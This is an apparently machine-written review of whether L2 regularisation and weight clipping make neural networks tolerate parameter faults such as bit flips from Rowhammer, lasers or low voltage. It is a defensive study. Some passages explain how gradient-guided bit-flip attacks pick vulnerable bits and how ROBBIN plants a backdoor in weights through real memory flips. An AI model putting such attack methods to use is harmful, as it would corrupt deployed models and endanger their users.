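# Weight regularisation and bounded weights as a defence against parameter faults in neural networks

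## What is a parameter fault attack, and how is tolerance to it measured?

A parameter fault attack corrupts a trained neural network through the hardware it runs on. The network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay in memory while it is in use, and someone who can disturb the chip or its memory can change a few of them. The network then mislabels images or gives bad answers, even though the program and the input are unchanged. A parameter fault is any change to a stored parameter after training, whatever its cause. Memory that runs at too low a voltage produces the same faults without an attacker.

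Much of the protection against parameter faults adds hardware or runtime checks, such as error-correcting memory or a checksum that the program verifies as it runs. Another approach changes only the training, keeping parameters small by penalising or forbidding large ones. A corrupted parameter might then do less harm, and the finished network runs on the same hardware at the same speed.

### Parameters, logits and margin

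A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. ResNet-18, an image classifier common in this field, has about 11.7 million of them.

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If a photograph of a cat gets 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, the margin is 3, and a fault changes the answer only if it eliminates that margin.

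Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a smoother quantity, the average cross-entropy loss. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, here about 0.94 for cat. The loss for each image is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so here the loss is about 0.07. It never quite reaches zero, so wider margins keep lowering it even after the network gets every training image right.

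### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Chips built for running networks commonly hold weights in fixed point, as whole numbers of a few bits each. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, set out the usual scheme. With m bits per weight and a quantisation range from −q_max to q_max, the stored integer is

Q(w) = w/Δ, rounded, where Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1).

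To use the weight, the chip multiplies the integer by Δ. Many implementations drop the fractional part of w/Δ instead of rounding it. This barely affects accuracy on fault-free hardware, but Stutz and colleagues found that it makes the network much more sensitive to bit errors.

With 8 bits and q_max = 0.1, Δ is 0.1/127, or about 0.0008. A weight of 0.03 becomes the integer 38, which is 00100110 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit changes the integer to 39 and moves the weight by 0.0008, which is unlikely to affect any network. The highest bit counts for −128 in the usual notation for signed integers, so flipping it changes 38 to −90 and the weight to about −0.07. The weight has changed sign and moved by about 0.1, the value of q_max. Flipping any bit in between moves the weight twice as far as flipping the bit below it.

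With q_max = 1, each of these changes would be ten times as large. The largest weight usually sets q_max, either for the whole network (global quantisation) or separately for each layer, which is now standard. A single outlying weight therefore widens the range for all the weights that share it, so a bit flip in any of them causes a larger error. This is the most direct link between weight size and fault damage, but a smaller absolute error may not reduce the damage if the other weights have shrunk too.

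### Where the faults come from

Laser light on a circuit can change the value it reads from memory. A glitch in the clock signal can make a processor carry out an instruction wrongly. Lowering the supply voltage below the safe minimum makes memory cells fail, at a rate that rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Chip designers sometimes accept these failures on purpose because low voltage saves energy. Stutz and colleagues estimate that the saving in on-chip memory is roughly 30% for a network that can tolerate one flipped bit in a hundred.

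The fourth cause is Rowhammer, a weakness of ordinary computer memory in which rapid access to one row of cells leaks charge from the neighbouring rows and flips their bits. It matters most for shared machines because it needs no physical access. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) adopts a threat model from earlier work in which the attacker is a user without special privileges whose program runs on the same computer as the victim's network.

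Some hardware attacks on a network leave its weights intact, so they are not parameter faults. In *Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks*, Hou, Breier and colleagues (2019) aimed a laser at the computation of activation functions on an embedded device. Yan and colleagues also cover bit flips in the program code that runs the network.

### Four fault models

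A fault model is a study's assumptions about which parameters change, how many change, and what values they take. Fault models vary widely between papers on fault tolerance, and a result that holds under one may not hold under another.

The simplest fault model lets one parameter take any value. It suits a search for single points of failure, which counts the weights and biases that can each alter an answer when changed alone.

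A stuck-at-zero fault makes a weight, a filter (a group of weights that scan an image together) or a neuron's output read as zero. For a single weight, the error equals the weight's value, so a small weight can only cause a small error. Protection against memory errors can also cause these faults. Stutz and colleagues mention one chip design that detects faulty memory reads and replaces them with zero, on the view that a missing weight is better than a wrong one.

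Under random bit errors, every stored bit flips independently with the same probability p. At p = 1%, a network with a million 8-bit weights has about 80,000 flipped bits, and roughly one weight in thirteen is wrong. Stutz and colleagues calculate that the errors at this rate are larger overall than the weights, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −0.65 decibels, compared with about 33.6 decibels for the ordinary rounding error of 8-bit storage. Standard error-correcting codes do not help much, because they repair one flipped bit per word and 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more. Errors are roughly independent in many chips, but some chips fail along whole columns of memory, and a cell that fails at one voltage tends to fail at lower ones too.

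Some bit flips are chosen by an attacker who knows the network and looks for the most harmful bits. Stutz and colleagues give this attacker full access to the weights and gradients and a budget of flips, with at most one per weight. The gradients show how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. An attacker could plausibly know this much, because many victims run openly published models, as Yan and colleagues point out, and side-channel attacks can leak the details of private ones. The budget is less realistic, since Stutz and colleagues concede that physical memory will not let an attacker flip every chosen bit. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to ruin overall accuracy, while in a targeted one, the attacker tries to force particular wrong answers without changing the network's other behaviour.

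Yan and colleagues state that random flips rarely affect a network and that fewer than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable. A handful of random flips will almost certainly miss every vulnerable bit. Random errors at low voltage still cause a network to collapse because they flip tens of thousands of bits, including some of the vulnerable ones.

### From simulation to real hardware

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first two attacks of this kind, both in software simulation. The single bias attack changes one bias. This can be enough because an output unit's bias adds directly to the logit of its class, so a large enough value makes the network predict that class whatever the input is. The gradient descent attack uses gradients to select which weights to change.

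In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan published the bit-flip attack, which became the standard test. In each round the attacker uses gradients to rank the bits within each layer, compares the best candidates across layers, and makes the flip that raises the loss most. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the attack's best-known result, in which flipping 13 of the more than 90 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 69% to 0.1%. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, so guessing would also achieve 0.1%. The result also weakened an earlier hope that fixed-point storage would be enough protection because it stops an attacker from giving a weight an extremely large value.

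Bit-flip attacks were first simulated, but by 2021 researchers had carried them out on real machines with Rowhammer, as Rakin and colleagues note. A laser can also corrupt weights, at least on a small scale. In *Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) used a laser on a microcontroller running a tiny network that sorts iris flowers into three species. Faults in 5 of the 320 bits in its first layer of weights cut accuracy from 93% to 30%, about the same as guessing. The laser could only turn zeros into ones. It did so as the chip read a weight, which left the copy in memory intact but affected the answer being computed just as a change in memory would have.

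In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. They produced eight flips, all on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. A single flip could cut the accuracy of well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%. Error correction was off, and the weights were in 16-bit floating point, a format in which one flipped bit can multiply a weight by tens of thousands.

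Nvidia recommended turning on error correction to defend against Rowhammer. In August 2026 the same researchers, with one more colleague, bypassed it with an attack named GPUThor. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports 387 double-bit errors that the card detected but could not fix, and only two triple-bit errors that it silently miscorrected. The team took control of the host computer but did not demonstrate damage to a model. The Next Web reports this takeover on four Nvidia workstation cards, whereas The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports it only on the RTX A6000. Nvidia says the same access patterns caused no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory.

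Several GPU attacks of 2026 have this wider aim. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier quotes a co-author of one of them, GDDRHammer, as saying that it gives an attacker read and write access to all of the CPU's memory. An attacker with that access could rewrite a model held there directly, without searching for vulnerable bits.

*ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) describes an attack that changes a network's weights to plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern. In tests on three off-the-shelf memory chips, using small classifiers for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of tiny images in ten classes), the backdoor worked on close to 90% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 83%. Earlier backdoor attacks chose bits that were ideal in theory, but flipping them also caused unwanted flips that weakened the attack. ROBBIN instead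 starts from the flips a given chip will actually produce. Real attacks of this sort therefore fall between the chosen and random fault models.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the security company Eclypsium remotely altered a chatbot's weights on an Nvidia platform, after which the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Nvidia replied that strong memory access protection blocks this route. The article does not attribute the change to a physical fault, so it is better evidence that altered weights are dangerous than that bit flips can alter them this way.

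### Penalising large weights and forbidding them

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss: a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's gradient for a weight w is 2λw, so in plain gradient descent with step size η each update becomes

w ← (1 − 2ηλ)·w − η·(gradient of the original loss).

In plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, while the gradient of the original loss counteracts the shrinkage where a large weight reduces that loss. Weight decay applies the shrinking factor directly to the weights instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The two methods are identical in plain gradient descent once the constants match, and people use the names interchangeably. They differ under adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. The L2 penalty's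 gradient is divided too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they otherwise would. Direct weight decay bypasses the division and shrinks all weights by the same fraction. In a paper that used Adam, "weight decay" can refer to either method.

Neither method sets a hard limit on the size of a weight. A weight can stay large if it reduces the loss enough, and one large weight is enough to widen a layer's quantisation range. Weight clipping resets any weight outside [−w_max, w_max] to the nearest bound at each training step, which guarantees that q_max never exceeds w_max. An older practice trims outliers to improve accuracy, so that the number format can represent the remaining weights more finely. Weight clipping instead applies the limit throughout training, and the network has to learn within it.

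Weights naturally grow much larger in some layers than in others, so a single limit for the whole network may constrain only a few layers. Stutz and colleagues therefore also use a per-layer limit. They train a network without clipping, divide each layer's largest weight by the largest in any layer, and scale w_max by that ratio, though never to less than a fifth of w_max.

They often combine clipping with random bit error training. At each step, this training computes the loss on the intact weights and on a copy with random bit errors, then updates the weights using both losses.

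### Measuring tolerance

One way to measure tolerance is to find the share of single faults that change the network's output. A tester injects one fault, checks whether the output changes, restores the parameter and moves on to the next. This share is a sensible measure for accidental faults, which can occur anywhere, but it can be badly misleading for attacks. If 0.01% of ResNet-18's bits were vulnerable, an attacker would still have more than 9,000 to choose from.

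Another way to measure tolerance is to inject many faults at once and run the whole test set. This gives the accuracy after faults or, equivalently, the robust error, which is the test error with the faults in place. For random bit errors, the result has to be averaged over many draws. Clean error, the test error without faults, is a poor guide to robust error. Stutz and colleagues trained two 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in whether the quantisation range was global or per-layer. The clean error was 4.63% with the global range and 4.36% with per-layer ranges. With one bit in 2,000 flipped at random, the robust errors were 86.01% and 5.51% respectively, where guessing gives 90%. Some studies instead report the drop from clean accuracy, which makes a network that was not very accurate to begin with look more tolerant than it should.

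For bit flips chosen by an attacker, Rakin and colleagues define robustness as the number needed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, needs 28 on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights. This number depends on the attack as well as the network. No search tries every combination of bits, so 28 is only an upper bound on the fewest flips needed, and a better search can lower it without any change to the network. Stutz and colleagues instead fix the number of flips allowed, at up to 320, and report the resulting robust error. They also built a stronger attack than the 2019 one, so a flip count from the older attack may overstate how safe a network is.

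## Why might smaller or bounded weights limit the damage?

Smaller weights can reduce both the error that a fault causes and the factor by which later layers multiply it. But the margin that protects against this error also comes from products of weights, so it tends to shrink too. The defence helps only if the error shrinks more than the margin does.

### How far one parameter can move

Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, worked out this comparison for a small network in which a fault can give any one parameter any wrong value. They wanted the network to compute one step of a cipher correctly even under a fault attack. It has a single hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the logits. Hidden unit j computes

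h_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·u_ij + a_j),

where the x_i are the inputs, the u_ij are the input weights and a_j is the hidden bias. Taking the larger of zero and the sum is an activation function called ReLU. The logit of class k is

y_k = Σ_j h_j·v_jk + b_k,

with output weights v_jk and output biases b_k. Let c be the correct class and r any other class, and suppose that a fault changes one parameter by δ.

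Raising the output bias b_r by δ raises y_r by δ and doesn't change the other logits, so the answer stays correct as long as δ is less than y_c − y_r. Lowering b_c by δ reduces this gap by the same amount. If r is the runner-up class, the limit on δ is the margin.

Changing the output weight v_jr by δ changes y_r by h_j·δ, so the limit on δ is (y_c − y_r)/h_j. If the hidden unit is off for this input, h_j is zero and changing the weight does not affect y_r.

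A fault in the hidden bias a_j changes h_j by δ, and h_j feeds every logit. The gap between classes c and r changes by δ·(v_jc − v_jr). The answer is therefore safe if, for every other class r,

|δ| < (y_c − y_r) / |v_jc − v_jr|.

Only the difference between the two output weights counts, because a unit that raises all logits equally does not change their order.

An input weight u_ij multiplies the input x_i, so changing it by δ has the same effect as changing the hidden bias by x_i·δ. The limit becomes

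|δ| < (y_c − y_r) / (|x_i|·|v_jc − v_jr|).

Alam and colleagues print the weight u_ij in their formula where the input x_i belongs. This must be a slip, since a weight on an input of zero cannot affect the answer, yet the printed formula still limits the size of fault it can tolerate. The printed formula also implies that a small input weight tolerates larger faults because it is small, but the size of the faulty input weight does not appear in the corrected condition.

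The two hidden-layer limits assume that the unit stays on. They remain safe if it doesn't, because ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, but they can be stricter than necessary. A downward fault can only reduce h_j to zero, and when the unit's input is far below zero, only a large upward fault has any effect.

In the photograph example, the logits are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.2 to cat, 0.8 to dog and 0.2 to ship, and one of the unit's inputs is 0.5.

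| Faulty parameter | Largest harmless change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bias of dog | margin | 3 |
| Output weight to dog | margin ÷ activation | 1.5 |
| Hidden bias | margin ÷ difference of output weights | 5 |
| Input weight | margin ÷ (input × difference of output weights) | 10 |

Small activations therefore protect output weights, and small differences between output weights protect everything in the hidden layer. Only a wide margin protects an output bias, the parameter that the single bias attack of 2017 changes. To tolerate any single fault, a network must meet all four conditions for every input. Alam and colleagues trained networks with L2 regularisation and looked for one that came close to meeting them. L2 regularisation does not impose the conditions, though, because its penalty, the sum of squared weights, does not include the margin.

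### The rescaling objection

All four limits depend on the margin, which shrinks when the weights shrink. Multiplying all the input weights and hidden biases of a trained network by s, all the output weights by t, and all the output biases by s·t scales every hidden activation by s and every logit by s·t. The order of the logits stays the same, so the network gives the same answer to every input.

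An output weight's limit is the margin divided by an activation, so it changes by a factor of s·t/s = t. The limits for hidden biases and input weights change by a factor of s·t/t = s, and the limit for an output bias changes by a factor of s·t. Each limit changes by the same factor as its parameter, so if the network could tolerate a 40% change in some weight before, it still can. However, the network with smaller weights is less tolerant of faults of a fixed absolute size.

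The objection is easy to see in fixed-point storage, where shrinking all the weights that share a quantisation range by a factor of ten also shrinks the range and the step Δ by ten, so the stored integer w/Δ stays the same. The original and shrunken networks have identical bits in memory and differ only in the scale factor the chip applies to them, so any given flip changes the answer in both networks or in neither. *MCEL* (2026), which proposes a training loss for quantised networks, likewise reports that the error from a flip is proportional to the step and that tolerance depends on the step and the margin together.

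Stutz and colleagues raise an objection to their own use of weight clipping. Clipping reduces the absolute error from a bit flip, but so would rescaling the weights, which does not make a network more robust. In one of their examples, clipping the weights at 0.1 increased the mean relative error.

The objection also limits what we can infer from a histogram of weights. In *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019) compared a regularised network with an overfitted one and found parameter standard deviations of about 0.048 and 0.45, respectively. They hypothesised that regularisation gives all units similar importance, so the others can take over when some fail. They may be right, but dividing every parameter of the overfitted network by 9.5 would narrow its distribution just as much without making any unit less important. Only a test with faults can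 show whether regularisation did more than shrink the parameters.

### Why training is different from rescaling

Training under a penalty can produce a different network rather than just a scaled-down one. If a network minimises the loss plus λ times the sum of its squared weights, no other network with an equal or smaller sum of squares can have a lower loss, because its total would also be lower. Wide margins lower the cross-entropy loss, so the penalty favours networks that achieve wide margins with small weights. Real training only approximates the minimum, but the penalty pushes it in this direction.

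Stutz and colleagues give a similar explanation for clipping. No single weight can grow past the limit, so the network has to add up contributions from more weights to produce a large logit. In their experiments, fewer weights were zero and more were large relative to the limit. With w_max = 0.1, the weights in some layers were up to five times smaller than without clipping. Such reductions multiply from layer to layer, so three layers with weights five times smaller would give logits 125 times smaller if nothing else changed. The clipped network still reached similar logits and confidence, so they conclude that it uses more of its weights to produce them.

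This idea is much older than the attacks. Cavalieri and Mirabella (1999), in *A novel learning algorithm which improves the partial fault tolerance*, found that ordinary training can leave a few weights far larger than the rest, and that faults in those weights caused most of the damage. They therefore tried to make the absolute values within each layer as even as possible. Once a weight reached a preset limit, their algorithm updated it only if the update made it smaller. Kamiura, Isokawa and colleagues (2000), in *On a Weight Limit Approach for Enhancing Fault Tolerance*, also forced weights into a calculated range, and reported that this never harmed the network's performance on new data.

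Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, trained small classifiers with more hidden units than the task needed and found no improvement in the worst case, because ordinary training did not use the extra units well. They had more success with a procedure that deletes unimportant units, then copies the most sensitive one and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. The outputs stay the same, but losing one of those weights now does half as much damage. They also tried three penalties on large weights, all of which made the networks more robust, but much less so than the copying procedure.

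### Zeroed weights lead to an L2 penalty

For a model that is linear in its weights, it is possible to calculate exactly what faults add to the expected loss. Let the output be

f = Σ_i w_i·φ_i,

where each φ_i is a feature, a fixed function of the input. The last layer of a deep network has this form if the earlier layers are fixed and free of faults. Let t be the target, and let the loss be the squared error (t − f)².

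Now suppose that each weight independently reads as zero with probability p. The term w_i·φ_i survives with probability 1 − p, so its mean is (1 − p)·w_i·φ_i and its variance is p(1 − p)·w_i²·φ_i². The variances of independent terms add up. The expected squared loss is the squared error of the mean output plus the variance:

E[(t − f_faulty)²] = (t − (1 − p)·f)² + p(1 − p)·Σ_i w_i²·φ_i².

The first part is the ordinary loss, except that the faults multiply the output by 1 − p on average. Training can compensate by making all the weights slightly larger. The second part is an L2 penalty in which each squared weight counts in proportion to its squared feature. Large weights therefore add more to the expected loss under faults of this kind, so penalising them during training helps the network tolerate these faults.

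Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, derived an equivalent formula for radial basis function networks. In the version he analysed, each hidden unit responds to how close the input is to a fixed centre. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the network's output is linear in them, and a dead hidden unit has the same effect as a zeroed output weight. If each hidden unit fails independently with probability p, and all hidden units' outputs have the same mean square g over the training data, the best weights are those of ordinary L2 regularisation with λ = p·g/(1 − p), apart from a common factor. With p = 1% and g = 1, λ is about 0.01. If the mean squares differ, the weights on units with larger outputs need a stronger penalty, which a single λ cannot provide.

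Sum rearranges the formula to show why the penalty encourages several weights to share in producing the output. The rearranged penalty contains only products of two different weights, each multiplied by −p and by the average product of their features. The expected loss falls when two features that tend to be active together contribute to the output in the same direction. The ordinary sum-of-squares penalty has a similar effect. One weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 on identical features give the same output with a penalty of only 0.5.

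Using weight decay against faults requires choosing λ, usually by comparing several values on a test set, but a trained network has too many possible faulty versions to test them all. Leung, Wang and Sum (2010), in *On the selection of weight decay parameter for faulty networks*, derived formulas that predict the average error of a faulty radial basis function network from its training error and trained weights. The formulas cover zeroed weights and multiplicative noise, which changes each weight by a random percentage. The predictions differed slightly from the measured test errors, but the best λ they gave was accurate.

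Multiplicative noise leads to the same kind of penalty. If the random relative change in each weight has mean zero and variance S, the expected squared loss rises by exactly S·Σ w_i²·φ_i². Mehrotra and colleagues had used the same reasoning for their penalties, arguing that large weights are the sensitive ones if faults are percentages of the weights. Takase, Kita and Hayashi (2001), in *Weight minimization approach for fault tolerant multi-layer neural networks*, likewise added the sum of squared weights to the training objective because they believed strong connections make a network sensitive to faults.

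In a network with several layers, the output is no longer linear in the weights. Murray and Edwards (1992), in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, approximated the effect of small multiplicative noise with a Taylor expansion. The main penalty is again a sum over weights, with the sensitivity ∂f/∂w_i in place of φ_i:

penalty ∝ Σ_i w_i²·(∂f/∂w_i)².

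Murray and Edwards tested the prediction by adding noise of up to 40% to the weights during training. The networks learned either to recognise eyes in photographs of faces or to recognise letters made of 5 × 5 pixels. They trained 35 networks per task at each noise level, then removed up to a quarter of the weights at random. Networks trained with more noise lost accuracy more slowly. The mathematical support is weaker than the experimental evidence because, as they acknowledge, the expansion is not quantitatively valid at 40% noise, and removing a weight changes it by 100%.

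*Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms* reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict theirs. In a radial basis function network, training with weight noise minimises only the ordinary squared error, so it cannot improve fault tolerance. The usual update for a weight is proportional to (t − f)·φ_i. Noise in the weights changes f linearly and does not affect φ_i, so it averages out over many updates and the penalty never takes effect. In a multilayer network, the noise also changes the gradients of the hidden layers and may not average out. The expected loss contains the penalty in both cases, but training is guaranteed to minimise it only if it is added to the loss explicitly. Mak, Sum and Leung (2011), in *Regularizers for fault tolerant multilayer feedforward networks*, added it explicitly for multilayer networks with zeroed weights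 or dead units, also using a linear approximation.

The formula with sensitivities also shows a limitation of plain L2 regularisation. Dividing all the weights and biases of one layer of a ReLU network by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs unchanged. Every product w_i·(∂f/∂w_i) for the weights also stays the same, so the network tolerates zeroed weights equally well. However, the plain sum of squares can change a great deal. Part of any reduction in that sum may therefore come from moving scale between layers, which does not protect the network.

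### Random bit errors depend on the largest weight

A flip of the bit worth 2^k changes the stored integer by 2^k in one direction or the other, and the square of that change is 4^k. If each of m bits flips with a small probability p, the expected squared change in the integer is about

p·(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(m−1)) = p·(4^m − 1)/3.

Multiplying by Δ² converts this into the units of the weight. Since Δ is q_max/(2^(m−1) − 1), the result is about (4/3)·p·q_max². With 8 bits, the factor is 1.35 instead of 4/3. In the linear model, random bit errors therefore raise the expected squared loss by approximately

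(4/3)·p·q_max²·Σ_i φ_i².

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) proves the exact version for the output of a single unit with integer weights. The exact version has an additional term of order p², because flips move each weight towards zero by a fraction of about 2p on average. In the squared loss, this shift also adds a term proportional to the remaining error t − f, which is negligible if the network fits its data closely.

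The highest bit accounts for three-quarters of the expected squared change. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) also finds that the error depends on the range, and calculates that moving from 8 to 16 bits reduces the typical error from one random flip by a factor of only √2. Under random bit errors this advantage disappears, because a 16-bit weight has twice as many bits that can flip.

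The formula for bit errors depends on only one weight, the largest, through q_max. The natural constraint is therefore a limit on the sum of squared weights when faults set weights to zero, and a limit on the largest weight when they cause random bit errors.

A small calculation shows the difference for an output that adds up 50 8-bit weights, with every feature equal to 1. In one case, p is the chance that a weight reads as zero, and in the other it is the chance that a bit flips. Here p is 1% in both cases. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the output as a percentage of its fault-free value.

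| Weights | q_max | Output | Zeroed weights | Random bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.4% | 16% |
| The same weights divided by ten | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4% | 16% |
| Fifty of 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Fifty of 0.1, with a weight of 1 elsewhere in the layer | 1 | 5 | 1.4% | 16% |

Dividing all the weights by ten does not reduce the relative error, which is consistent with the rescaling objection. Spreading the same output over fifty small weights reduces it by a factor of about three for zeroed weights and ten for bit errors. A single outlier elsewhere in the layer cancels the whole reduction for bit errors but does not affect the reduction for zeroed weights. Only a bound rules out such an outlier, but L2 regularisation makes one less likely because a single weight of 1 adds as much to the L2 penalty as a hundred weights of 0.1.

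Spreading the weight across all fifty features works in this example only because they are equally useful. If only five carried information about the class, limiting each weight to 0.1 would reduce the output to 0.5, and the margin would shrink as fast as the error caused by a fault. Bounded weights therefore require a network with spare capacity.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many bit flips an attacker would need. Five well-chosen flips of the highest bit cancel the output of the first network in the table, while the network with fifty weights of 0.1 and no outlier needs fifty. This count covers only the last layer. In a deep network, the attacker can also choose a weight in an early layer, where one wrong value affects many later units. Bounding the weights does not by itself guarantee any minimum number of flips.

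## Does L2 regularisation make networks more fault tolerant?

Whether L2 regularisation helps depends on the fault. Networks trained with it have tolerated zeroed weights much better than networks trained without it, and in one small regularised network, very few single faults could change the answer. But raising the penalty above its usual strength did not help networks tolerate flipped bits in their weights, and in the best-documented test it made them less tolerant.

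### A cipher step with few harmful faults

Alam and colleagues reported the largest gain. Their network computes one step of AES, the standard method for encrypting data. The step combines a byte of the message with a byte of the secret key and looks up the result in a fixed table called the S-box. A single fault during encryption can be enough to break AES, so designers want this step to output nothing if it can't output the right answer.

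The network has eight inputs, one for each bit of the message byte. It has 128 hidden units and 256 outputs, one for each possible answer. Training builds the key byte into the weights rather than the network taking it as an input, so each key byte needs its own network.

Alam and colleagues trained networks with and without L2 regularisation and converted the parameters to low-precision integers. In simulation, they changed one parameter at a time to each wrong value that the number format allows, about 30 per parameter, and tried all 256 inputs with each wrong value. This makes 264,011,776 combinations of parameter, wrong value and input. The table shows how many of these combinations gave a wrong answer.

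| Faulty parameter | Number in the network | Wrong answers without L2 | Wrong answers with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1,024 | 147 | 0 |
| Hidden biases | 128 | 21 | 0 |
| Output weights | 32,768 | 6,810 | 32 |
| Output biases | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34,176 | 6,978 | 32 |

The regularised network had 218 times fewer harmful cases. The rate fell from about one in 38,000 to one in 8 million.

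Alam and colleagues counted 6,810 harmful cases in the unregularised network, so at most 6,810 of its 32,768 output weights could cause an error. This contradicts their statement that almost every output weight could do so if the fault was well chosen. The output biases, the easiest target for the single bias attack of 2017, were harmless in both networks, probably because the number format has no value large enough to overcome the margin. Alam and colleagues nevertheless credit the regularised network with preventing that attack.

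Both networks have the same total number of cases, which suggests that they used the same number format and that the faults were equally large in absolute terms. If so, smaller weights alone would have made the regularised network less tolerant, by the rescaling argument. The gain must then come from a different arrangement of weights, with wider margins relative to the network's activations.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from L2 regularisation alone. Alam and colleagues used the tolerance conditions in the previous section to pick the regularised network from several candidates, and a model picked for its fault tolerance will usually look better than the average model trained the same way. They don't report λ, the number of candidates or the results for the others. The detailed counts also cover only one key byte, although the paper plots fault rates for unregularised networks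 with five different keys.

The task is also unusual because the network will only ever receive 256 inputs, it trains on all of them, and Alam and colleagues accepted only networks that got every one right. An image classifier has to classify new images, and some of those will have narrow margins however well it was trained. The factor of 218 is therefore a poor guide to what L2 regularisation would do for an image classifier.

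The extra time and circuitry come from replacing a lookup table with a wide network, not from L2 regularisation. Alam and colleagues built both on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The network took 96,910 clock cycles, or 753 microseconds, to compute what the table gave in one cycle of 3.85 nanoseconds. It also needed 18 times as many logic cells. AES with a 128-bit key performs this lookup 160 times for each 16-byte block, so a single network circuit would take about 0.12 seconds per block. The network's advantage is that it can tolerate some faults, whereas any fault in the table's circuit gives a wrong answer, according to Alam and colleagues.

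An L2-regularised network with 64 hidden units had about the same fault rate as the unregularised network with 128, and it took 349 microseconds instead of 753. This result is more modest than the factor of 218, but probably more useful.

Alam and colleagues also caused faults in the running network by disturbing the chip's clock. They describe the results as consistent with the simulation but give no numbers. If one fault in 8 million were harmful, a test with a few thousand glitches would almost certainly produce no errors, but it would probably produce none at a rate of one in 100,000 either. A clock glitch also disturbs the computation, not just the stored parameters, so this is weak support for the simulated rate.

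Ren (2024), in *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, found no benefit from L2 regularisation in even smaller networks, which had two hidden layers of ten units each and classified patients in two medical datasets. Ren flipped one of the high bits in each weight in turn, recorded the lowest accuracy for each layer, and averaged the results over ten training runs. With λ at 0.001, accuracy fell as far as it did without a penalty.

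Ren's number format has a fixed range many times wider than the weights, most of which lie between −1 and 1, so a given flip moves a weight equally far whether or not training has shrunk it. The same was apparently true of the AES networks, so the format alone can't explain why only one of the two studies found a gain. The measure of tolerance probably matters more. Ren looked at the most harmful flip, while Alam and colleagues counted all harmful cases. Their regularised network still has single faults that cause errors, so it would look much less impressive by Ren's measure. Networks with ten units per layer also have little spare capacity to share work among more weights.

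### Zeroed weights favour L2 over no penalty and over L1

In the previous section's linear model, zeroed weights add an L2 penalty to the expected loss, so L2 regularisation should help most against this fault. Experiments are consistent with this. In *Adversarial Fault Tolerant Training for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their paper on parameter distributions, Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019) set weights to zero at random in networks trained with and without regularisation. With half the weights at zero, the regularised network classified 84.78% of images correctly, compared with 54.49% for the unregularised one.

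Both networks classified handwritten digits, an easier task than those in the rest of the paper, which uses CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). Duddu and colleagues don't report the λ they used for the comparison.

They found similar gaps for other faults. With half of the filters faulty, accuracy was 79.90% with regularisation and 51.43% without. With 60% of the units dead, it was 93.46% with regularisation and 69.08% without. The code they print for the filter tests zeroes individual weights inside the filters, each with the same probability, so these faults may have been scattered weight faults rather than failures of whole filters, which would be a different and possibly harder test.

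Luck can strongly affect accuracy when this many weights fail. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit classifier five times from different random starting points. With 40% of the weights at zero, its accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation between runs of 31 percentage points, slightly more than the 30-point gap that Duddu and colleagues found for zeroed weights. Dangarikar and Merkel's networks were also trained against manipulated images, which may have made their accuracy vary more between runs. Duddu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for weights, filters and units, so luck is unlikely to fully explain it, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

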